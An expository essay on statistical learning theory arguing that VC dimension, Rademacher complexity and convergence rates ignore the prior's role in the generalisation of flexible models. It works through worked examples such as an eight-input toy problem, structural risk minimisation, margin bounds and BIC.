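# Why VC dimension and convergence rates miss the prior's role in the generalisation of flexible models

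## Generalisation, hypothesis classes and priors

Generalisation is the success of a fitted model on cases that were not used to fit it. A spam filter that sorts all of its training messages correctly may only have memorised them, in which case it may fail on new ones. Statistical learning theory sets out conditions under which good performance on old cases carries over to new ones. Two of its standard tools are the VC dimension, which measures how large a set of inputs a family of functions can label in every possible way, and the convergence rate, which describes how fast error falls as examples accumulate. Neither accounts well for large neural networks, which can reproduce almost any training data. By the standard reasoning, this should make them poor predictors, yet they often predict well. One explanation is that these tools leave out the prior, which is the weighting of functions that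 a learner starts from before seeing any data.

### Training error, true error and the class

A supervised learning problem begins with n examples, each an input x with its label y, all drawn independently from one source. The learner picks a function f that turns inputs into predicted labels, and a loss scores each prediction, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The training error is the average loss on the n examples. The true error is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook, define the generalisation gap as the second minus the first, so that

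true error = training error + generalisation gap

This holds by definition, but it is useful because optimisation can usually drive the training error down, leaving the gap. Nobody can observe the true error directly, so practitioners estimate it on a test set not used for fitting.

Bounding the gap for a single function f, chosen before the data arrive, is much like judging the error of an opinion poll. The function gets each example wrong with some fixed probability, and its error rate on n examples settles near that probability as n grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most √(log(1/δ)/2n), which is about half a percentage point for 50,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence. If f makes no mistakes on the sample, a sharper argument lowers the bound to log(1/δ)/n. Both formulas assume that f was chosen in advance, but a learner chooses f after looking at the data. Among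 many candidates some will look good by luck, so a guarantee has to account for the whole set from which f was chosen.

A model's hypothesis class is the set of all functions it can represent. For a straight-line model, this is every line, and for a neural network, it is every function that some setting of the weights computes. A small class tends to have a small gap between training and test error, but it may contain nothing close to the truth, so that the training error is also high and the model underfits. A model with a large class can overfit, which means it fits the training data but fails on new cases.

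Size alone does not determine which small class to use. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 18. The learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The function f(x) = x fits, and so does x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which predicts 9 at zero where the first predicts 0. The first function belongs to the class a₁x + a₀, which has 19² = 361 members. The second belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which also has 361. Most readers will feel that the second class was contrived to fit the three points, but that feeling is a preference among functions, which class size does not capture.

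A flexible model is one whose class is rich enough to fit nearly any labelling of the training data. Flexible models are often also overparameterised, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than training examples. Hardt and Recht describe an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters and 50,000 training images in ten categories. It classifies every training image correctly and about 89 per cent of the test images. When experimenters replace the training labels with random ones, the same architecture still fits them all, but test accuracy drops to the 10 per cent that guessing would give. The gap between training and test accuracy grows from about 11 percentage points to 90, even though the class is the same in both runs.

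### Priors and regularisers

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it pick one function over another when both fit the data. Some bias is unavoidable because the labels a learner has seen do not logically determine the labels it has not seen. One way to supply this bias is to restrict the hypothesis class. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues instead for keeping a class that can represent almost any function and adding a soft preference for some of its members over others.

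A prior is the Bayesian form of that preference, a probability P(f) for each function, fixed before the training data D are seen. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior, the weighting after the data:

P(f | D) = P(D | f) P(f) / P(D)

The denominator P(D) is the marginal likelihood, or evidence. It is the probability of the training data averaged over every function in the class, weighted by the prior. When the labels have no noise, the learner applies Bayes' rule by removing every function that disagrees with an observed label and rescaling the weights of the rest to sum to one (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994, *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*).

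Most practitioners never write down a prior. They add a regulariser, a penalty on the training loss that makes some solutions cheaper than others, and the commonest choice is the sum of the squared weights. MacKay, in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, shows what this amounts to. Let E(w) be the squared-error loss at weights w, and let the penalised loss be βE(w) + (α/2)Σwᵢ². Read the first term as the negative log probability of the data under Gaussian noise, and the second as the negative log of a Gaussian prior on the weights, with mean zero and variance 1/α. Then

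log P(w | D) = log P(D | w) + log P(w) − log P(D)

= −βE(w) − (α/2)Σwᵢ² + constant

The right-hand side is the penalised loss with its sign reversed, plus a constant. The weights that minimise the penalised loss therefore maximise the right-hand side, and a heavier penalty corresponds to a narrower prior. The abstract of MacKay's *Bayesian interpolation* uses the phrase "regularizers (priors)", and for most purposes here the two terms are interchangeable.

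Minimising a penalised loss yields one setting of the weights, whereas Bayesian prediction averages over the whole posterior. Suppose three functions have posterior probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first predicts 1 while the other two predict 0. The most probable function predicts 1, but the average gives 0 a probability of 0.6. Haussler and colleagues warn that the most probable hypothesis can predict quite poorly for this reason. An explicit penalty may also be only a small part of a learner's inductive bias. In the image classifier above, switching off the squared-weight penalty only moved test accuracy from 89.05 to 89.31 per cent, so the network's bias towards good functions must come mostly from its architecture, training data or training procedure.

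A prior on weights matters only through the functions those weights produce. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) distinguishes the support of the resulting distribution, meaning all the datasets to which it gives any probability, from the way it spreads probability among them. A flexible model is not necessarily a complex one, because it can have very wide support and still put most of its probability on simple functions.

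Wilson illustrates the difference with a polynomial of degree 15, penalising the coefficient of xʲ by γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1. By the algebra above, this penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(2γʲ), so the coefficients of high powers start close to zero and grow only if the better fit outweighs the penalty. On three regression problems of varying difficulty, averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial at every sample size. The two degree-15 models have the same hypothesis class, so the class cannot explain any advantage of the penalised one over the other.

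One can also put a prior directly on functions rather than on weights. A Gaussian process is such a prior, under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006, cited in Broderick, 2025). Its covariance function sets how strongly the values at any two inputs vary together. With a common choice of covariance function, the process can fit almost anything while giving most of its weight to smooth, simple curves.

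### Eight inputs, two priors

A small example isolates the effect. The hypothesis class contains all 2⁸ = 256 ways of labelling eight inputs with 0 or 1. The learner observes four inputs, all labelled 0, and has to predict the label of a fifth.

A uniform prior gives each function probability 1/256. Sixteen functions agree with the four observations, one for each way of labelling the remaining inputs. Eight of them give the fifth input a 0 and eight give it a 1, so the two labels are equally likely. Ebtekar and colleagues use the same counting argument to prove that, for any number of inputs and labels, the functions that fit the data divide equally among the possible values at any unseen input. A learner with a uniform prior over all functions can therefore only memorise the data it has seen.

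A different prior puts weight 1/4 on the function that is 0 everywhere, 1/4 on the function that is 1 everywhere, and spreads the remaining half evenly over the other 254, which get 1/508 each. The same sixteen functions fit the four zeros. The all-0 function has weight 127/508 and the other fifteen have 15/508 in total, so the marginal likelihood of the four zeros is 142/508, or about 0.28, against 0.06 under the uniform prior. The functions that also label the fifth input 0 have a total weight of 134/508, so the probability that the fifth label is 0, given the four zeros, is 134/142, or about 0.94.

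Both learners have the same class of 256 functions and the same data. Any quantity that depends only on the class, or only on the class and the inputs, therefore has the same value for both, even though one learner's predictions are guesses and the other's are fairly confident.

Confident predictions help only when the true function is one the prior favours. We measure the loss on each prediction as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the learner gave to the observed label, so a coin-toss guess loses one bit. The total loss over all eight inputs is then log₂ of one over the prior weight of the true function. This is always 8 bits for the uniform learner. For the other learner, it is 2 bits if the true function is constant and just under 9 otherwise. The other learner therefore does six bits better on two functions and about one bit worse on each of the remaining 254, so it would do worse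 on average if all 256 were equally likely to be true. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this point.

MacKay's paper makes nearly the same comparison on real measurements. The task, from a 1993 competition, was to forecast hourly energy use in a building from weather and time, with many inputs of doubtful relevance. MacKay gave each input its own penalty constant, and hence its own prior variance, and estimated the constants from the training data. He then trained the finished networks further under the ordinary penalty, which had only three constants. Error on held-out validation data rose by 5 to 30 per cent, while networks trained further under the first prior did not overfit. The effect was weaker on the competition's test period, where other sources of error dominated, and the ordinary penalty did better on one of the three quantities forecast, heating water.

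In the eight-input example, the favoured functions were also the simple ones. Simplicity can be measured formally by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object in some fixed programming language. No procedure can compute it in general, though the size of any compressed file that reproduces the object, plus a constant for the decompressor, is an upper bound. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the choice of language. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity under a code that gives the shortest codewords to the most probable functions. The second prior above corresponds to a code with two-bit codewords for the constant functions and nine-bit codewords for the rest, and a different code could give a two-bit codeword to 01101001.

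### The two charges

The first charge is that the VC dimension ignores the prior. It depends only on the class of functions, so in the example it is 8 for both learners. In 1994, Haussler and colleagues responded to practitioners who found bounds of this type far too pessimistic. They traced part of the pessimism to the worst-case assumption that the target is the hardest function in the class, which makes no allowance for beliefs about which functions are likely. Wilson also makes the charge against Rademacher complexity, a related measure of how well a class can fit random labels. The appendix to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes the charge precise, at least for finite classes. It gives a bound that penalises each function according to its prior weight, and this reduces to the textbook bound on class size when the prior is uniform. Under that prior, the eight-input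 learner learned nothing about the fifth label.

The second criticism is that convergence rates also ignore the prior. A rate such as 1/√n or 1/n describes how error falls when n is large. If the true function f has positive prior weight P(f), a poor prior adds at most log₂(1/P(f)) bits to the total loss, so the added loss per example goes to zero as n grows. Two learners can therefore have the same rate but differ greatly at realistic sample sizes. This criticism is less clear-cut than the first. Wilson and Izmailov also describe a model whose class contains the truth but whose prior is spread so evenly that the posterior concentrates on the truth inefficiently. With infinitely many functions, that inefficiency might change the rate itself, in which case the rate would depend on the prior.

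## The VC dimension and what its bound leaves out, 1968 to 1998

The simplest bound on the generalisation gap covers a finite hypothesis class. Its proof divides a failure probability among the functions in the class. A prior could set each function's share, but the standard proof makes the shares equal. The VC dimension extends the argument to infinite classes and keeps the equal division.

### Equal shares of the failure probability

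Write |H| for the number of functions in the class. The bound for one function chosen in advance rests on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, which limits the probability that training and true error differ by more than ε to 2e^(−2nε²). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, extends it to all |H| functions at once with the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. The probability that some function in the class has a gap above ε is then at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

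gap ≤ √((log |H| + log(2/δ)) / 2n)

The bound depends on |H| only through its logarithm, so searching a large class loosens it only slightly. With 60,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the bound is 1.2 percentage points for a class of a million functions, little more than twice the figure for a single function.

The prior could enter the proof at the step that sets the sum of the failure probabilities to δ. That step divides δ equally among the functions, so each gets a share of δ/|H| and the same bound, however implausible it is. But the shares need not be equal, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to each function separately and the union bound only requires the shares to add up to δ. A theorist could give plausible functions larger shares, and so tighter bounds, as long as the shares do not depend on the data. The prior-weighted bound mentioned earlier does this.

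The same division occurs in the sharper bound for functions that make no training errors. A function with true error ε gets n independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). Summing this probability over the class bounds the true error by (log |H| + log(1/δ))/n, which is about 0.03 percentage points for a million functions and 60,000 examples.

A neural network is also a finite class once a computer stores its weights. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) points out that p parameters of 64 bits each can specify at most 2^(64p) functions, so log |H| is at most about 44p. For a million parameters and 60,000 examples, the first bound is 19, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

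### Counting labellings

If the class is infinite, log |H| is infinite and the argument above fails. The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting labellings instead of functions, since two functions that give the same labels to a set of inputs have the same error rate on it. They had a draft of their results in July 1966, announced them in 1968, and published the proofs in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971).

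The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on n inputs. Thresholds on a line, for example, label x with 1 when x ≤ a and with 0 otherwise. There are infinitely many thresholds, but on n inputs they produce only n + 1 labellings, one for each place the threshold can fall relative to the inputs. The class of all open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, by contrast, produces all 2ⁿ. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that either Π(n) equals 2ⁿ for every n, or it never exceeds nᵏ + 1, where k is the smallest n for which Π(n) is less than 2ⁿ.

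A class shatters a set of inputs if it produces every possible labelling of that set. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if there is no largest one. One shattered set of size k shows that d is at least k, but showing that d is below k requires ruling out every set of that size. Thresholds that label points 1 below a cutoff and 0 above it have d = 1, because they cannot label the lower of two points 0 and the higher one 1. Straight lines in the plane shatter any three points that do not lie on a line, but no set of four. In p dimensions, linear classifiers have d = p + 1.

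Sauer's lemma turns the VC dimension into a limit on the growth function. For n greater than d,

Π(n) ≤ C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) ≤ (en/d)ᵈ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For thresholds, the sum is 1 + n, which is exactly right. Up to d inputs, the number of labellings can double with each input added. Beyond d it grows only as a power of n, so its logarithm is of order d log n instead of n.

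To use this count, Vapnik and Chervonenkis compared the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. If some function has a gap above ε on the first sample, then with probability at least one half its error rates on the two samples differ by more than ε/2, provided n is at least 2/ε². Only 2n inputs now matter, and on these the class has at most Π(2n) labellings. When examples are swapped at random between the two halves, any one labelling shows so large a difference with probability at most 2e^(−ε²n/8). The union bound over labellings, together with the factor of two from the first step, gives

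P(some function has a gap above ε) ≤ 4 Π(2n) e^(−ε²n/8)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and applying Sauer's lemma yields a common textbook form, which Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, also uses:

gap ≤ √((8d log(2en/d) + 8 log(4/δ)) / n)

The equal shares remain in this proof, except that they now go to labellings instead of functions.

### The bound at 60,000 examples

For a class with a VC dimension of 100, a sample of 60,000 and 95 per cent confidence, the first term under the root is 800 × 8.09, or about 6,470, and the confidence term adds only 35. Dividing the sum by 60,000 and taking the square root gives 0.33. A classifier from this class that made no training errors could therefore be wrong on a third of new cases without violating the bound. Reducing this figure to 0.05 would take about 3.9 million examples.

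With the same sample of 60,000, the bound reaches 1 at a VC dimension of about 1,370, so this form of the bound needs roughly 44 examples per unit of VC dimension to rule anything out. A linear classifier on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs and hence a VC dimension of 3,073, which already exceeds that limit.

Some of this comes from looseness in the proof. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues give upper and lower bounds showing that the best possible guarantee of this kind is √((d + log(1/δ))/n), up to a constant factor. Since √(100/60,000) is about 0.04, better constants might reduce the 0.33 by a factor of about eight.

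Once d reaches 2n, however, better constants cannot make the bound small. Suppose the class shatters some set of 2n inputs, and the source draws inputs uniformly from that set and labels them all 0. The training sample contains at most n of the 2n inputs. Because the class can produce every labelling of the set, it includes a function that is right on every input in the sample and wrong on the rest. That function has zero training error and a true error of at least one half, so not every function in the class has a small gap for this source.

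The VC dimension was designed to determine when a guarantee this strong is possible. A class is agnostically PAC learnable if, for any tolerance, some sample size is enough for a learner to come that close to the best true error in the class, with high probability, whatever the source of the data. For binary classification, this is possible exactly when the VC dimension is finite, and then any learner that minimises training error will do. The equivalence does not always extend beyond binary classification. Ebtekar and colleagues list other problems, including some in high-dimensional linear regression, where learning succeeds although uniform convergence fails.

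The guarantee thus covers every source, even those nobody will meet, and every function in the class, even those no training procedure would return. In the same paper, Vapnik and Chervonenkis relaxed the requirement to cover every source. They proved that, for a given source, uniform convergence holds exactly when the expected logarithm of the number of labellings on n examples, divided by n, goes to zero. That condition depends on which inputs are common, but it still counts every labelling equally.

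### Neural networks and a sine wave

In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1988) applied these results to neural networks of threshold units. The sample sizes they derived grow at least as fast as the number of weights. In Zhao's short version of the underlying count, a network of such units with p parameters produces at most (en)ᵖ labellings on n inputs. Shattering N inputs requires 2ᴺ labellings, so 2ᴺ ≤ (eN)ᵖ, and N is at most of order p log p.

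Modern networks mostly use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The VC dimension of these networks depends on their depth as well as their number of parameters. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proved that the largest VC dimension of a network with W parameters and L layers lies between a constant times WL log(W/L) and a constant times WL log W. Unless the network has nearly as many layers as parameters, these bounds agree up to a constant factor, so the largest VC dimension is of order WL log W.

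Their lower bound comes from an explicit construction that stores labels in the binary digits of weights. One part of the input selects a weight, and the other selects a digit position. The first layer reads out the selected weight, and the later layers strip off its digits a few at a time and output the selected digit. With N such weights of 16 digits each, the network can reproduce any table of 16N labels. If it strips off eight digits at a time, the construction takes 13 layers and N + 9,830 parameters. With a million parameters, the network therefore has a VC dimension of at least 15.8 million.

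At 60,000 examples, this network can produce every labelling of a suitable sample twice as large, so Π(2n) is 2²ⁿ and the bound comes to 3.3. The bound would fall below 1 only at about 700 million examples. This network is artificial, with nearly a million inputs, and another architecture of the same size may have a smaller VC dimension. But the VC dimension would have to be more than ten thousand times smaller to bring the bound below 1 at 60,000 examples. It is so high because the network can implement lookup tables whose weights have to be correct to the sixteenth binary digit. These functions count in full towards the VC dimension, even though a prior that favoured coarser settings would give them little probability.

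Even a class with a single parameter can have an infinite VC dimension. Zhao mentions the functions that output the sign of sin(ax). If the inputs are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, setting a = π(1 + 10 + 1,000) = 1,011π makes the first and third outputs negative and the second positive, because the values of ax are 101.1π, 10.11π and 1.011π. Any other pattern, on any number of these inputs, can be matched in the same way, again by storing the labels in the digits of a parameter, with one decimal digit of a/π for each label. Matching many labels this way takes an enormous a. A penalty on large a would discourage such fits, but the VC dimension would stay infinite because the penalty does not remove any function from the class.

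The VC bound fails as a way to compare neural networks of different sizes. In a textbook Neal quotes, Abu-Mostafa and colleagues defend using the bound to compare models, even though its values are too high, because it "tends to be equally loose for different learning models", so a lower VC dimension still indicates better generalisation. However, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, note that the VC dimension rises with the number of parameters, while the measured error of networks that are already large tends to fall or stay level. Neal adds that an upper limit on error cannot show that a model with a high VC dimension will do badly.

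### Moving the whole class

An invariance shows that the VC dimension encodes no preference for any kind of function. For any class of binary functions and any fixed function g, flipping every member's output wherever g is 1 gives a new class with the same VC dimension, as Ebtekar and colleagues show in a short proof. On any set of inputs, the flip maps different labellings to different labellings, so the number of labellings does not change and the new class shatters exactly the same sets as the old one.

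On the eight inputs used earlier, the class containing only the two constant functions has VC dimension 1. Flipping with g = 01101001 turns it into the class containing only 01101001 and 10010110, which also has VC dimension 1, so the bound on the gap is the same for both. The arithmetic example works the same way, because the contrived cubic class is the class of straight lines with x³ − 4x² added to every member. VC dimension does not apply directly to that example, which has 19 possible labels, but Ebtekar and colleagues prove the same invariance for the Natarajan dimension, the counterpart of VC dimension for more than two labels.

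The invariance arises because the bound has to hold for every possible source, and so for every true labelling. The union bound counts error patterns, and f's error pattern on a sample is f's labelling flipped wherever the true label is 1. The count therefore cannot give more weight to one labelling than to another.

Rademacher complexity is a later measure that takes the actual distribution of inputs into account. Attach a random sign σᵢ, plus or minus one with equal probability, to each input. The complexity of a class F of real-valued functions is the average, over samples and signs, of the best match that any member achieves:

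Rad(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

If F contains the loss of each function in the hypothesis class, the expected value of the largest gap is at most 2 Rad(F). This bound is poor if the class can match random signs on typical inputs, but not if it can do so only on inputs that never occur. Rad(F) improves on the VC dimension in this respect, but adding a fixed function g to every member of F still leaves it unchanged. The addition contributes the term (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) to the match, which is the same for every f and averages to zero.

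This also holds for linear functions, although the standard bound seems to contradict it. The bound multiplies the typical length of an input by the length of the longest allowed weight vector and divides by √n. Classes with small weights therefore get better bounds, which looks like a reason to prefer small weights and hence to use the usual squared penalty. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this apparent preference is an artefact of the proof. Subtracting a fixed vector w₀ from every weight vector leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, so the bound can replace the length of the longest weight vector with the greatest distance from w₀, for whichever w₀ makes this distance smallest. The bound then depends on the radius of the set of weight vectors and not on its position. For example, the class of all weight vectors within distance 1 of zero has the same Rademacher complexity as the class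 of all those within distance 1 of a given vector of length 1,000.

Prior knowledge enters the classical theory through the choice of class. The bound on true error includes the training error as well as the gap, and a poorly chosen class will fit the training data badly, so the learner can detect the bad choice. In Bayesian terms, choosing a class is a weighting with only two levels, in or out. It works when somebody knows enough to pick a small class that contains a good function. A flexible model contains both good and bad functions that can have zero training error, so neither the training error nor the gap separates them.

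### Structural risk minimisation

Classical theory can express a preference within a large class through structural risk minimisation, which Ebtekar and colleagues credit to 1974 work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. This method arranges the functions in a sequence of classes H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, each containing the one before. The learner minimises the training error plus a penalty that grows with k, the position of the class in the sequence.

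The penalty comes from dividing the failure probability unequally. Give class k the share δ/(k(k + 1)), since these shares add up to δ over the whole sequence, and apply the VC bound within each class. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in every class then satisfies

gap ≤ √((8dₖ log(2en/dₖ) + 8 log(4k(k + 1)/δ)) / n)

where dₖ is the VC dimension of class k.

The sine family illustrates the gain. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and class k contains the functions with |a| up to 10k. Functions in the tenth class have |a| at most 100 and change sign at most 31 times on that interval, so the class has a VC dimension of at most 32. With 60,000 examples, the bound for its members is 0.200, even though the full family has an infinite VC dimension. Not knowing the right class in advance raises the bound only to 0.201.

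Classical theory therefore did have a place for a prior. The shares δ/(k(k + 1)) are weights fixed before seeing the data, though they apply to classes of functions instead of individual functions. Valle-Pérez and Louis accordingly class structural risk minimisation as a non-uniform bound, whose value depends on the function chosen, and the plain VC bound as a uniform one.

The theory gives no rule for ordering the classes. Flipping every member of the sine family with an arbitrary function g produces a sequence that has the same VC dimensions and penalties at every step but favours functions close to g. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that if the sequence as a whole can represent any function, the learner need not underfit, but it has no guarantee against overfitting unless the preference happens to suit the problem. The bound remains valid, but when the functions that fit lie far along the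 sequence, the penalty is so large that the bound is not useful.

The preference is also coarse, because within a class, every function outside the previous class gets the same penalty. The bound in the example comes almost entirely from dₖ, the size of the class, rather than from the class's share of δ.

### Margins and the size of the weights

The VC dimension also does not reflect the penalty that practitioners use most, which is on the size of the weights. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by 0.001 changes none of the labels it assigns, so a limit on the size of the weights excludes no classifier. The VC dimension remains p + 1 however strict the limit is.

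For a bound to depend on the size of the weights, it has to use more than the predicted label. Networks for binary classification usually output a real number whose sign is the label and whose distance from zero is the margin. A class γ-shatters a set of inputs if there are reference values rᵢ, one for each input, such that for every labelling some function in the class is at least γ above rᵢ where the label is plus and at least γ below it where the label is minus. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest set the class γ-shatters. Functions with small weights cannot vary much between inputs, so they may fail to γ-shatter a set they shatter in the ordinary sense.

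Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, used this to challenge the rule that a network needs at least as many examples as parameters. Bartlett's *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, the conference version, sets out the main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class has a true error below the fraction of training examples that it gets wrong or gets right with a margin under γ, plus

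√((2/n)(D log(50en/D) log₂(1250n) + log(4/δ)))

where D is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ/16. Training by squared error tends to keep the first term small. With targets of plus and minus one, any example that is wrong or has a margin below γ contributes at least (1 − γ)² to the total squared error, so a low total leaves room for few of them.

The second term depends on the weights but not on the number of units. Sigmoid units have bounded outputs that vary smoothly. In a network with ℓ layers of these units and bounded inputs, if the absolute values of the weights into each unit add up to at most A, the term is of order (cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) × √(log p / n), up to further logarithmic factors, where p is the number of inputs and c is a constant. A two-layer network with limited weights can have any number of units and an infinite VC dimension, yet still have a finite fat-shattering dimension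 at every scale.

Bartlett also connected the theorem to regularisation. Nesting the classes by their limit A, as in structural risk minimisation, gives a single bound that holds for all values of A. Minimising this bound means minimising a training error term plus a penalty on the weights. Bartlett took this as support for weight decay, which penalises squared weights, and for early stopping, which halts training while the weights are still small. By 1998, classical theory could therefore explain why a regulariser might matter more than the number of parameters.

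The theorem's bound is too large to be useful. For D = 100 and 60,000 examples, the second term is 0.99, three times what the plain VC bound gives for a VC dimension of 100. Adding layers makes the bound much larger. If cA is 2, the factor in front of the root is 8 for two layers and 2⁹¹, more than 10²⁷, for 13 layers. The theorem supports a claim about what generalisation depends on, but it is little use for predicting how well a particular network will generalise.

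The fat-shattering dimension does not favour small weights as such either. Its definition allows any reference values rᵢ, so adding a fixed function to every member of a class shifts the reference values and leaves the dimension unchanged. The bound's second term is therefore the same for functions close to some complicated g as for functions close to zero. Centring the class on zero is sensible if good functions tend to lie near zero, which is an assumption about the data.

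Both structural risk minimisation and Bartlett's theorem assign each function the capacity of the smallest set in the sequence that contains it. That capacity depends on the worst functions in the set. If a set of networks with limited weights contains a few that memorise, every other network in the set gets the same poor bound, even if the memorisers occupy a minute fraction of the weight settings and training almost never produces them. Valle-Pérez and Louis identify this strong inductive bias within the hypothesis class as what the VC bound misses in neural networks. Dividing the class into finer sets reduces the problem. In the limit, each function has its own set and its own share of δ, and the shares form a prior over functions.

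## Convergence rates and when the prior drops out of them, 1978 to 2026

For a model with a fixed number of parameters, the prior's effect on the marginal likelihood stays bounded while the other terms grow, so statisticians can reasonably ignore the prior in large samples. Ignoring it is harder to justify when the number of parameters grows with the data. It is unjustified for some problems in which the unknown is a whole function, because the prior can determine the convergence rate.

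### The marginal likelihood in large samples

Let d now stand for the number of parameters instead of the VC dimension, and let p(θ) be the prior density at parameter values θ. The marginal likelihood is the average of the likelihood over that prior:

P(D) = ∫ P(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

In a regular model, different parameter values always give different distributions, and the log-likelihood curves downwards in every direction around its maximum. With many examples, the likelihood then has one sharp peak, at the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, and the width of the peak in each direction is of order 1/√n. The prior barely changes across such a narrow peak, so the integral is roughly the height of the peak times its volume times the prior density at θ̂. The volume is proportional to n^(−d/2). Taking logarithms gives

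log P(D) = log P(D | θ̂) − (d/2) log n + R

R = log p(θ̂) + (d/2) log 2π − ½ log det J

up to an error that vanishes as n grows. Here J is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves per example. The fit term usually grows in proportion to n and the penalty grows with log n, but R stays bounded. The prior density appears only in R.

In *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, Schwarz (1978) dropped R and proposed choosing the model with the largest sum of the other two terms. Statisticians now call this rule the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. Maximum likelihood alone always selects the largest model available, because extra parameters can only improve the fit. Akaike's earlier criterion subtracts one unit of log-likelihood per parameter at every sample size. BIC subtracts ½ log n per parameter, which is more than one unit when there are eight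 or more examples.

Schwarz proved that the remainder R is bounded for linear models within the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian. The prior "need not be known exactly", as long as it gives each candidate model some probability and has a density within each model that is bounded and stays away from zero. Schwarz's earlier work had shown that the leading term depends on the prior only through its support. BIC therefore depends on which models have any prior probability, but not on how the prior spreads probability within them.

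The size of R is easy to calculate for a single Gaussian mean. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the examples average 0.3, and two learners have Gaussian priors centred on zero, one with variance 0.1 and the other with variance 10. After 5 examples, the marginal likelihood of the data is 5.0 times as high under the narrow prior as under the wide one. After 5,000 examples with the same average, the ratio is 6.4, and it stays there as more arrive. The penalty rises from 0.8 to 4.3 between 5 and 5,000 examples, and it keeps rising after that.

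But R is bounded only for a fixed number of parameters, and it can be very large when there are many. If a Gaussian prior is already wide compared with the parameters, making its standard deviation 100 times larger lowers R by log 100, or 4.6, per parameter. At 60,000 examples, the BIC penalty is 5.5 per parameter. For a model with a million parameters, this change in the prior would lower R, which BIC discards, by 4.6 million, while the BIC penalty would be 5.5 million.

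BIC ranks the image classifier described earlier below uniform guessing among the ten categories, although the classifier predicts far better. With 1.65 million parameters and 50,000 training images, the classifier's penalty is about 8.9 million. Guessing has no parameters, and its log-likelihood is −50,000 × log 10, or about −115,000. Guessing would therefore score better by 8.8 million even if the classifier gave every training label a probability of 1. The expansion does not apply to the classifier because it requires many more examples than parameters and a likelihood with a single sharp peak.

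The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the corresponding result for the posterior. It applies to a regular model that has a fixed number of parameters and contains the true distribution, with a prior density that is continuous and positive at the true parameter values. As n grows, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with covariance J⁻¹/n. Neither the centre nor the covariance depends on the prior, so different priors lead to nearly the same posterior.

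### Estimating many means

Whether a sample is large enough for the prior to stop mattering depends on the number of examples per parameter. Suppose a learner has to estimate many unknown means drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 0.1, and has n measurements of each mean with a noise variance of 1. The sample average has an expected squared error of 1/n. A Bayesian whose prior matches the true distribution multiplies each sample average by n/(n + 10), which pulls it towards zero. This gives an expected squared error of 1/(n + 10), the same as the sample average would have with ten more measurements of each mean.

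With 5 measurements per mean, the sample average has an error of 0.2 and the Bayesian estimate has an error of 0.067. Ignoring the data and always answering zero would give an error of 0.1, half that of the sample average. With 5,000 measurements, the errors of the sample average and the Bayesian estimate are 0.0002000 and 0.0001996. Both methods converge at the rate 1/n, and the ratio of their errors tends to 1, as one would expect from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. One cannot tell from the rate or the limit that the sample average has three times the error of the Bayesian estimate at n = 5.

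The data can also grow by adding means instead of measurements per mean. A million means with five measurements each give five million data points, but the error per mean is still 0.2 for the sample average and 0.067 for the Bayesian estimate. The ratio stays at three because each parameter still has only five measurements. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not apply, since the number of parameters grows with the data. Overparameterised networks have less than one example per parameter, and in this problem, even with one measurement per mean, the sample average's error would be 11 times that of the Bayesian estimate.

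A learner with a large collection of means can estimate the prior from the data. Averages of 5 measurements have a variance of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so a learner who knows the noise variance can subtract 0.2 and recover a prior variance close to 0.1. This works only if the means share a common distribution, which is also a prior assumption, though a weaker one.

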